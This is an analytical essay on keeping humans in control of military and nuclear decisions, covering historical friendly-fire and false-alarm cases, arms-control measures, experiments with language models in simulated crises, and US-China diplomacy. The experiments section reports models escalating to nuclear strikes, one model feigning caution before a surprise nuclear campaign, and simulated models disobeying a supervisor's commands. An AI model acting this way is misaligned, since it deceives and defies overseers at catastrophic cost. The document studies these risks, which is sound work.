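The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were closer to what people usually fear about automation. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS, 2017), killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained its operators to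 trust the software.

That arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot crews faced only nine ballistic missiles, in skies where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. They engaged all nine, almost certainly with success, but the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills crews needed to track other aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training to make that control useful.

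The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data, while the Patriot crews accepted incorrect classifications. In each case, someone was in a position to prevent the shot but lacked time and a reliable way to check the information.

### The selection problem

Comparing Petrov and the NORAD officers with the Vincennes and Patriot crews cannot show how often humans help. People remember a near miss because somebody stopped it, and they tell the story with that person at the centre. Accounts of even famous cases can differ on details. Carter's national security adviser received a night-time call about 2,200 incoming missiles, which Robert Gates, later defense secretary, dated to November 1979 and Kimball (2019) dates to 3 June 1980.

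The 147 American conferences are a better sample because officers recorded them whether or not they were dramatic. But no missile attack was under way during any of them, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have been right every time. The count therefore can't show how well officers would have recognised a real attack.

In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark made the opposite error. They did not fire on an Iraqi jet approaching in the Persian Gulf, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy then told its captains more clearly that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Captain Rogers was operating under those revised rules a year later.

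Nobody knows how a machine would have done in the same cases either. In June 1980, a program that compared NORAD's messages with the sensor data could have caught the error, and NORAD later added software to make this kind of check. Petrov's reasoning would have been harder to automate. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles", he told *The Washington Post*, in a passage reproduced by the National Security Archive. A programmer could have written a rule to treat such a small attack as a false alarm, but only if they had anticipated the situation, and the rule would have been dangerous if an enemy had learned of it.

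People also differ in how they respond to the same mistake. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that one centre put its unit on alert, while the others recognised the error. A procedure that depends on one officer's judgment is therefore riskier than the typical officer's behaviour would suggest.

### Locks, hotlines and rules at sea

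A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Allied forces had some of those weapons on their aircraft under light American guard, and American officials feared that an ally or a rogue officer might use one. The locks kept that decision with the president. The United States had reason to install them whether or not the Soviet Union locked its own weapons.

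Washington also wanted Moscow to learn of the idea, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. In December 1962, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. The disclosure did little harm to US security, because knowing that a weapon has a lock does not help an enemy open the lock or defend against the weapon.

There is little sign that the speech quickly changed Soviet practice, and Podvig writes that similar devices came much later. At first, Moscow kept control by storing warheads apart from missiles and aircraft, under separate custody. When Soviet engineers later designed a command system for missiles with warheads installed, they aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. Moscow's reason for this control also seems to have been unconditional.

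Military drawbacks still limited the use of locks. The US Navy kept them off its submarine missiles during the Cold War, partly because a submarine that lost contact with its commanders might never receive the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, but the Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the locks gave the president only nominal control over those missiles.

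The hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous year, American staff had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The new teletype link let leaders explain an ambiguous move before the other side reacted. In the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to investigate an attack on the USS Liberty. War on the Rocks reports that American presidents used the link again during the 1973 war and in 2016, when Barack Obama warned Vladimir Putin about election interference.

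A hotline doesn't oblige anyone to be candid. Soviet leaders seem to have learned of the November 1979 false alarm from the American press. Leonid Brezhnev complained to Jimmy Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". The US-China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026 could suffer from the same lack of candor.

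The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement limited behaviour more directly. American and Soviet warships had been following, harassing and sometimes hitting each other. The two navies agreed to avoid collisions, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side built or where it sent them. Officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had damaged most other contacts. In 1985, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Some still occurred, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

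### Delegation, Perimeter and the submarine rules

American leaders also loosened central control when they feared it would fail in a war. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. A human would still have made the decision, but it would have been a commander with less information about the wider crisis and less political authority than the president. Eisenhower kept the arrangement secret, so it could do little to deter an attack. He accepted a greater risk of mistaken use to reduce the risk that American forces would be unable to respond.

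Soviet leaders faced the same problem and developed Perimeter, the system behind the "dead hand" stories. If an attack destroyed normal communications, Perimeter could launch special rockets that would transmit the firing order directly to missiles in their silos. Before it could do so, leaders had to issue a preliminary command, and a reserve command post then had to confirm nuclear explosions and the loss of both the political leadership and the General Staff's main command post.

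Specialists disagree about what would have happened next. In the most alarming version, the system would have sent the order automatically. The National Security Archive describes a semi-automatic system in which a few officers in a deep bunker would launch the rockets, and reports that Blair was uneasy about even that much automation. Podvig says nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers had, but he cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have announced to the adversary during a crisis. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way.

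This is modest evidence that leaders wanted a person in the decision even when they feared a strike that would kill them. Podvig's account doesn't explain why the automatic mode lacked support, so we can't tell from this case whether the main reason was fear of an accident, distrust of the technology or reluctance to give up control. The case does show that a government can turn down the option of committing itself through delegation.

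Restraint in submarine warfare collapsed. Under a protocol signed in London in 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the crew and passengers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather and nearby land or ships made them safe. Britain, the United States, Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union accepted these rules.

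A submarine that obeyed these rules gave up most of its advantages. It had to surface, where even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it, and it had no room for a captured crew. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which let Germany argue that they were no longer civilian. A German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning on the day Britain entered the war, apparently by mistake and against orders, and Germany removed its restrictions over the following months. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

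### When restraint lasted

| Measure | Military cost of complying | How clear was the line? | Value if the other side cheated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action links | Low for most weapons, higher on submarines | Clear to the owner, invisible to the rival | High | Lasted and spread |
| 1963 hotline | Very low | No limit on conduct | Some, as a way to send warnings | Lasted |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Low | Fairly clear, and visible from the other ship | Some, since avoiding collisions still protected one's own crew | Lasted, with some violations |
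| 1936 submarine rules | High in war | Blurred once merchant ships carried guns | Little | Collapsed |

The pattern fits the model of the two rivals. Restraint lasted where each side gave up little by keeping it and gained something from it whatever the other did. Clear rules also helped, because a captain could see a gun turning towards the ship and complain about it at the next annual meeting. But four cases are too few to tell which condition mattered most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together.

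A world war tested the 1936 rules within three years, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought the war that would have tested their measures. The Cold War agreements might have collapsed as quickly as the 1936 rules did. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. The record is therefore better evidence that rivals can restrain themselves in peacetime and in crises than that they would keep doing so in a war.

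The closest military AI equivalent of a permissive action link is a lock that stops a weapon from firing without a person's code. Such a lock suits nuclear missiles, but small drones and interceptors that must work fast or without a radio link are more like the submarines of 1939.

Violations would also be harder to detect, since a navy can photograph a ship that comes too close but not the software setting that makes the ship's missiles wait for an officer's approval. A government could change that setting overnight across a whole fleet. If the missiles then fired by mistake, an annual meeting between officers would come too late, and the side responsible might not know why its system had fired.

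The NORAD alarms may also be a misleading guide to how easily officers would notice an AI system's error. The chip that failed in 1980 produced random numbers that differed between command posts, and officers noticed because the attack made no sense. An AI system that misinterpreted the same satellite data might send every post an identical, plausible account of an attack, with reasons attached. Officers would then have fewer contradictions to alert them, unless they still had a source of information that did not pass through the system.

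## Experiments and surveys on what human involvement adds

Rivals share an interest in human control only if a person makes an accidental war less likely. If an officer misses most of a machine's mistakes, or makes new ones, keeping the officer doesn't lower *k*, the expected cost of such a war in the model of two rivals, and neither side gains from the other's restraint. Experimenters can test whether a person helps more directly than historians can, because they can give people and machines the same problem and change one condition at a time.

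### Language models in simulated crises

Many recent experiments put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the place of national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that companies have long since replaced. In each simulation, one model played eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

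All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up 0.2% of its actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

Later models used nuclear weapons far more often in a simulation reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

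Those results depended heavily on the rules. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. An accident rule also occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because this rule made an already extreme move more aggressive. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

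*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates when models made single decisions. Researchers from the Washington think tank CSIS and the AI company Scale AI gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

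Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because each game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made some 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scenarios, the models and the way each player responded to the other's escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected war when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers. In their first game, the players went several turns without war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations.

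### Are people more restrained?

No people played in these games, so the rates don't show that models are more dangerous than people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three versions of ChatGPT. The teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, and the models simulated teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine.

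The models weren't consistently more aggressive than the experts. All three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let an AI weapon choose targets. In the second half of the game, that weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Expert teams that had been restrained in the first half then took aggressive action 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. The experts' figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so only the gap between the experts and GPT-4o is large enough to mean much.

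The experts argued with each other, while the simulated advisers mostly agreed. Telling a model that all its advisers were pacifists, or that all were "aggressive sociopaths", did not detectably change its choices. A government that replaced a committee with one of these models would lose the disagreement that makes a committee useful.

In a more recent comparison, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of MBA students in four crisis exercises. The models' choices matched the students' 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 16% to 33% in the second. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the crises developed, but the students escalated more moderately. Each exercise had only one set of student choices, so the study can't show how often two groups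 of students would have agreed.

The evidence that the models are inconsistent is stronger. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be different.

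The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch at least 93% of the time in every language and scenario.

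### From a game to a command post

A model may behave differently in a command post than it does in a game. The instructions in these games often encouraged aggression. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, did not mention civilians, and always made launching the winning move. Touchent also presented the decision as a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. In some of Payne's scenarios, the briefing included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again".

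The actions a model can choose from also matter. The most useful thing the NORAD officers did in June 1980 was compare the screen with the sensors, which a model can't do if it has to choose between a threat and a strike. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. On these and the other questions, the models that chose it mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

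Human players also know that nobody will die. In *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue that wargames are useful for exposing how people think under pressure, not for calculating the best move. There is almost no record of nuclear war against which to check human or AI players. Payne adds that the human record may make us look better than we are, since the only nuclear crises we can study ended without nuclear use.

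I would therefore put little weight on the escalation rates and more on how easily they change. A deadline or a change of language shouldn't make a model's advice reckless when it was cautious before, and a buyer who tested the model under only one set of conditions could miss the danger. That is a good reason not to let today's models decide alone, but it doesn't show that an officer reading their advice would spot the bad answers.

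### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest military experiment on what human involvement adds, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Automation bias was worst among people who knew a little about AI, and those who knew more trusted it more appropriately.

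In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8% of the time and the public 18%. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference.

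This is encouraging, but the cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. They rejected correct AI advice in 44% of all the trials the researchers counted, compared with 45% for the public. Some of those people may have been confident in their first answer, which the experiment couldn't distinguish from distrust of the machine. Still, training that makes officers sceptical of a machine's errors might not make them more willing to accept its correct advice.

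The cadets identified each aircraft themselves before they saw the advice, an advantage that officers often lack. The Patriot crews in 2003, for example, worked with a classification the system had already made. The machine in the experiment was also wrong often enough to keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds in command posts, reviewers will get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer.

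The results also call for caution because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they were students, not experienced officers. The experiment also could not measure what happens when a machine misses a threat and gives no warning, which was closer to the danger the crew of the USS Stark faced.

### Teams of people and machines

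There is much more evidence from civilian work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was largest on decisions, such as judging whether something was genuine, and the pairs did better when creating content. Pairing helped when the person was better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better.

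The same researchers' follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI, which produces text and images. It draws on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, which AI agents found and analysed. Human-AI pairs again beat people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the machine alone, pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the machine working alone. If performance follows a bell curve, the average pair would do better than about 70% of people working alone but only about 36% of the better performer's attempts.

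The machine's lead over people was largest in decision tasks. This weakens the case for human control, since approving a strike is a decision. But results varied greatly between experiments, and few of the experiments resembled a military crisis. Pairs did better when the person and the machine handled different parts of the task. The researchers didn't test whether this division caused the improvement, but that explanation fits the NORAD case, where the officers had their own view of the sensors.

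An average across many tasks can't tell an army whether to keep a particular reviewer. Suppose a machine recommends firing, and a person can only approve or block the shot. The value of that person depends on four things:

- *e* is the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong.
- *h* is the share of wrong shots that the person blocks.
- *f* is the share of correct shots that the person blocks by mistake.
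- *R* is how much worse it is to fire wrongly than to block a correct shot.

Ignoring wages, the reviewer does more good than harm if *ehR* > (1 − *e*)*f*. The table shows how large *R* must be for a fairly good reviewer, who blocks 90% of wrong shots and 10% of correct ones.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | How much worse a wrong shot must be for review to help |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 times as bad |
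| 10% | Equally bad |
| 1% | 11 times as bad |
| 0.1% | 111 times as bad |

On a ship under missile attack, a human reviewer would probably do more harm than good if the machine is right 99% of the time and blocking a shot could lead to the loss of the ship. A reviewer would be more likely to help in a busy civilian air corridor in peacetime, where more of the machine's recommendations would be wrong and shooting down an airliner would be far worse than waiting.

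Nuclear warning is different because real attacks are so rare. A system that checks for missiles once a minute and gives a false alarm only once in ten million checks would still produce a false alarm about every 19 years. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, about 98% of the system's alarms will be false. Even a mediocre reviewer could then prevent a catastrophe, and if the country's missiles can survive an attack, the country loses little by waiting. So human review could be valuable in a nuclear command post even when the machine is accurate enough to make review pointless in missile defence.

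### What people say about human control

Surveys can show whether people would support human control and why, but not whether it works. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries published in 2021, 61% of adults opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported them. About two-thirds of the opponents objected that machines should not be allowed to kill, so improving the machines might not change their minds.

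AI researchers make a similar distinction. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 of them for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military work, especially logistics.

Public support for restraint can depend on what rivals are doing. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them. The finding is a decade old, and it's hard to say whether Americans would still react this way or whether people in China would.

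Future officers seem interested in AI but wary of it. The West Point cadets found it more exciting than the young civilians did, but also worried more about its dangers. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Kahn and colleagues also cite Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that military respondents could trust AI in theory but remain conservative about how the armed forces should use and oversee it.

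The experts in the Taiwan game had to set rules for an AI weapon, which is a better test than asking for their opinions. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well trained its crew was. Neither made a detectable difference to the rules the experts recommended. With 48 teams, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. But the result suggests that officials might not change the level of human control just because engineers report better or worse accuracy.

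In survey experiments cited by Payne, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz also found some evidence that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave less to human choice.

### If machines decide better than people

If machines became both more accurate and more restrained than the officers who check them, human review would raise *k*, and rivals would share an interest in removing the officers. Each rival would even have reason to want the other to automate. Anyone who defends human control only as a way to prevent accidents has to accept this possibility.

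Part of this case is already well supported. The two meta-analyses show that adding a person to a machine that outperforms them often makes the result worse, so nobody can assume that a human in the loop makes a decision safer. Developers also seem able to influence how restrained a model is. In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4 never launched a nuclear strike, while the version without safety training regularly did. In Touchent's test, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch in English unless its side was losing, even though launching guaranteed victory.

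The experiments don't show whether machines would be more restrained in a real crisis. Researchers can measure accuracy only when they know the right answer, so the meta-analyses mostly cover tasks that people understand well. The crisis games have no agreed right answers, and few of them include people. The case for keeping a person involved rests largely on situations that neither kind of experiment covers.

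One such situation arises when every copy of a program makes the same mistake. Only one of about thirty Soviet command centres acted on the false order of the 1970s, whereas thirty copies of a program could all have acted on it. An army might use several different models to check each other, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn in their follow-up that models from different families may still make similar errors. People also make the same mistakes, especially when they have had the same training and rely only on the same screen.

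Enemies will also try to deceive the machine. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 played cautiously for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th. Gemini had identified the mismatch between GPT-5.2's words and actions but still predicted a conventional attack. Human leaders have fallen for similar tricks, so this doesn't prove that an officer would have done better. But a machine has an additional weakness, because an enemy who obtains a copy can test thousands of deceptions on it in private and then use a successful one against every unit that relies on the machine.

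It is harder to judge what people add in unfamiliar situations. A person can sometimes recognise that the situation no longer fits the plan, as Petrov did, but the Patriot crews of 2003 did not. The students and the models agreed less in the second round of the exercises than in the first, and the researchers had no way to tell which was adapting better. On this point the reply to the objection is plausible, but little evidence supports it.

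A rival would also have to believe that the machine was safe. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They describe simulations in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning didn't remove the danger. If a model's answer can change with a deadline or from one run to the next, a few good test results won't reassure a rival much. Human control is also difficult to verify, but rivals have decades of experience judging how each other's officers behave.

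Accountability is a reason to keep people involved even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. After a wrongful attack, the victims and their government will want someone to explain it, and a commander who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to be careful. But accountability doesn't require a person to approve every shot, because a state could hold the commander who activated the system responsible for where and when it was used. Blaming an operator who had two seconds to press a button would give the public someone to punish, but it wouldn't make another wrongful attack less likely.

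## What governments have said, signed and voted for

Official texts show what governments are willing to say, but not how their armed forces act. Diplomats can argue for months over a phrase, so the final wording shows how far each government would go in public. So far no international agreement on human involvement in military AI is legally binding. The texts differ in which decisions they cover, who accepted them and whether rival governments published the same words.

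### What Washington and Beijing each published

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). A readout is one government's summary of a meeting, and the other side doesn't have to accept its wording. BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that Beijing's summary made the same point. Because it appears in both summaries, the Lima statement is the firmest the two governments have put on record about human control.

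The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had gone further, promising to keep humans in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Under the Lima wording, either country could let AI interpret radar data as long as a person gave the order. On the rest of military AI, the two leaders stressed only that countries should develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner", which does not clearly rule out any weapon.

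Even this narrow statement took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two sides bargained over when and where to announce the policy, not over whether to follow it. In their view, each government had already decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, whether or not the other did the same. If they are right, the Lima statement recorded policies that the two governments had adopted independently.

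A year and a half passed before the two governments agreed to resume talks on AI. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods and renewed access for American beef, but nothing about AI. Two days later, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to share "best practices" so that non-state actors could not get hold of powerful models. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. They do share that interest, but a government could keep its models away from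 terrorists and still let its own drones choose their targets.

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more. The two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet on these points, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same points. The Chinese readout, as quoted by War on the Rocks, also said "AI must be kept under human control". The American passages on AI contain no equivalent statement.

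The leaders' remarks differed in the same way. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI development under human control. According to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*, Trump had written that day that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). China had thus stated a principle that the US neither repeated nor contradicted. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments had agreed to talk and to report accidents.

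The United States and China did not quite agree on what to call the technology either. The White House announced that the two leaders would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American phrase, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. Xinhua continued to use "AI". Trump uses the new term for all AI, but researchers use it more narrowly, and in their sense a promise about "super intelligence" would cover few if any of the weapons now in service. Nobody seems to intend that reading, but a treaty lawyer would want the term defined.

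### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent announced the understanding of 19 November 2026 in a television interview the next day, and described its scope in more than one way. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A little later he spoke of launching a "major military operation".

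A rule for any military decision would cover a ship's missile defences and a drone over a trench, while a rule for launching major operations would cover neither. Under the second rule, a president could order a campaign and then let software pick every target, because a human would have been involved in launching it. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the two governments used in Lima, since a person can be involved in a decision without being able to change it.

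Beijing's account was broader and vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Taken literally, that covers civilian AI as well as weapons. But Xi was saying what the countries should do, and Global Times did not report that Trump agreed.

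| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same point |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing in the fact sheet; Bessent speaks of keeping models from non-state actors | A government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same, and AI "must be kept under human control" |
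| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A human involved in "any" military decision by AI, or in "major" operations | AI should always remain under human control |

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin could have put the understanding in writing in the peace declaration they agreed on in Shenzhen the same day. All three governments published versions that differed mainly in the order of the names, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. The declaration says that a nuclear war must never be fought, and it also covers UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. Neither Ozimek nor The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) lists human control of AI among the declaration's contents, although Trump did say that he and Xi thought AI guardrails were good. Fakti's *Trump and Xi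 agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent's account also left it unclear whether the two sides had agreed on any written mechanism or a date for more talks.

An unwritten understanding has some value. Bessent called it one of the main achievements of the trip, and Trump would suffer some political damage if an American system started a battle on its own a month later. But a Chinese diplomat who wanted to complain would have no agreed text to cite. Bessent also didn't say that Putin, who was in the same city, had accepted the limit.

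### Declarations open to many states

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The first version included the promise of human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions. The United States dropped that promise when it reissued the declaration that November with its first group of supporters. The remaining commitments cover matters such as legal review, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and they still allow a state to field a weapon that chooses its own targets.

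The Trump administration has not withdrawn the declaration but appears to pay it little attention, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

A series of international summits on military AI has lost the support of the United States and China. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 governments, including both of these, endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. In Spain in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 governments present signed on, and neither the United States nor China did.

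China refused to join the declaration in Spain but supported human control in principle. Li Chijiang, the arms control official who led its delegation, told the summit that countries should give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and ensure that relevant weapon systems always remain under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The word "relevant" lets each government decide which of its weapons count. A state that prefers to set its own terms can say this in a speech and doesn't need a shared declaration, which others might later quote against it.

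### The Geneva talks and the votes in New York

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been working on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group decides by consensus, so any member state can block a sentence. In September 2026 the group agreed on a text. In November the convention's review conference gave the group two more years to work but no mandate to negotiate a new treaty, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a treaty by 2026.

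The consensus rule makes the September text better evidence of common ground than a declaration that reluctant states can skip. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the convention, and any of them could have blocked the text. But the rule also pushes the wording towards what the most reluctant of them will accept. The group deals with autonomous weapons, so its work does not cover decision-support systems, where the main danger is that humans are involved only in name.

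The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no state has a veto. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia opposed it, China abstained and the United States voted in favour. A second passed in 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. A third passed in 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting against.

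The first two resolutions asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and set up informal consultations in New York, but they did not restrict any weapon. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that Geneva is the right place to discuss them. India objected that a second forum would duplicate the first. India's objection has some merit, but a government that insists on Geneva also keeps its power to block agreement, so its choice of forum can affect the outcome.

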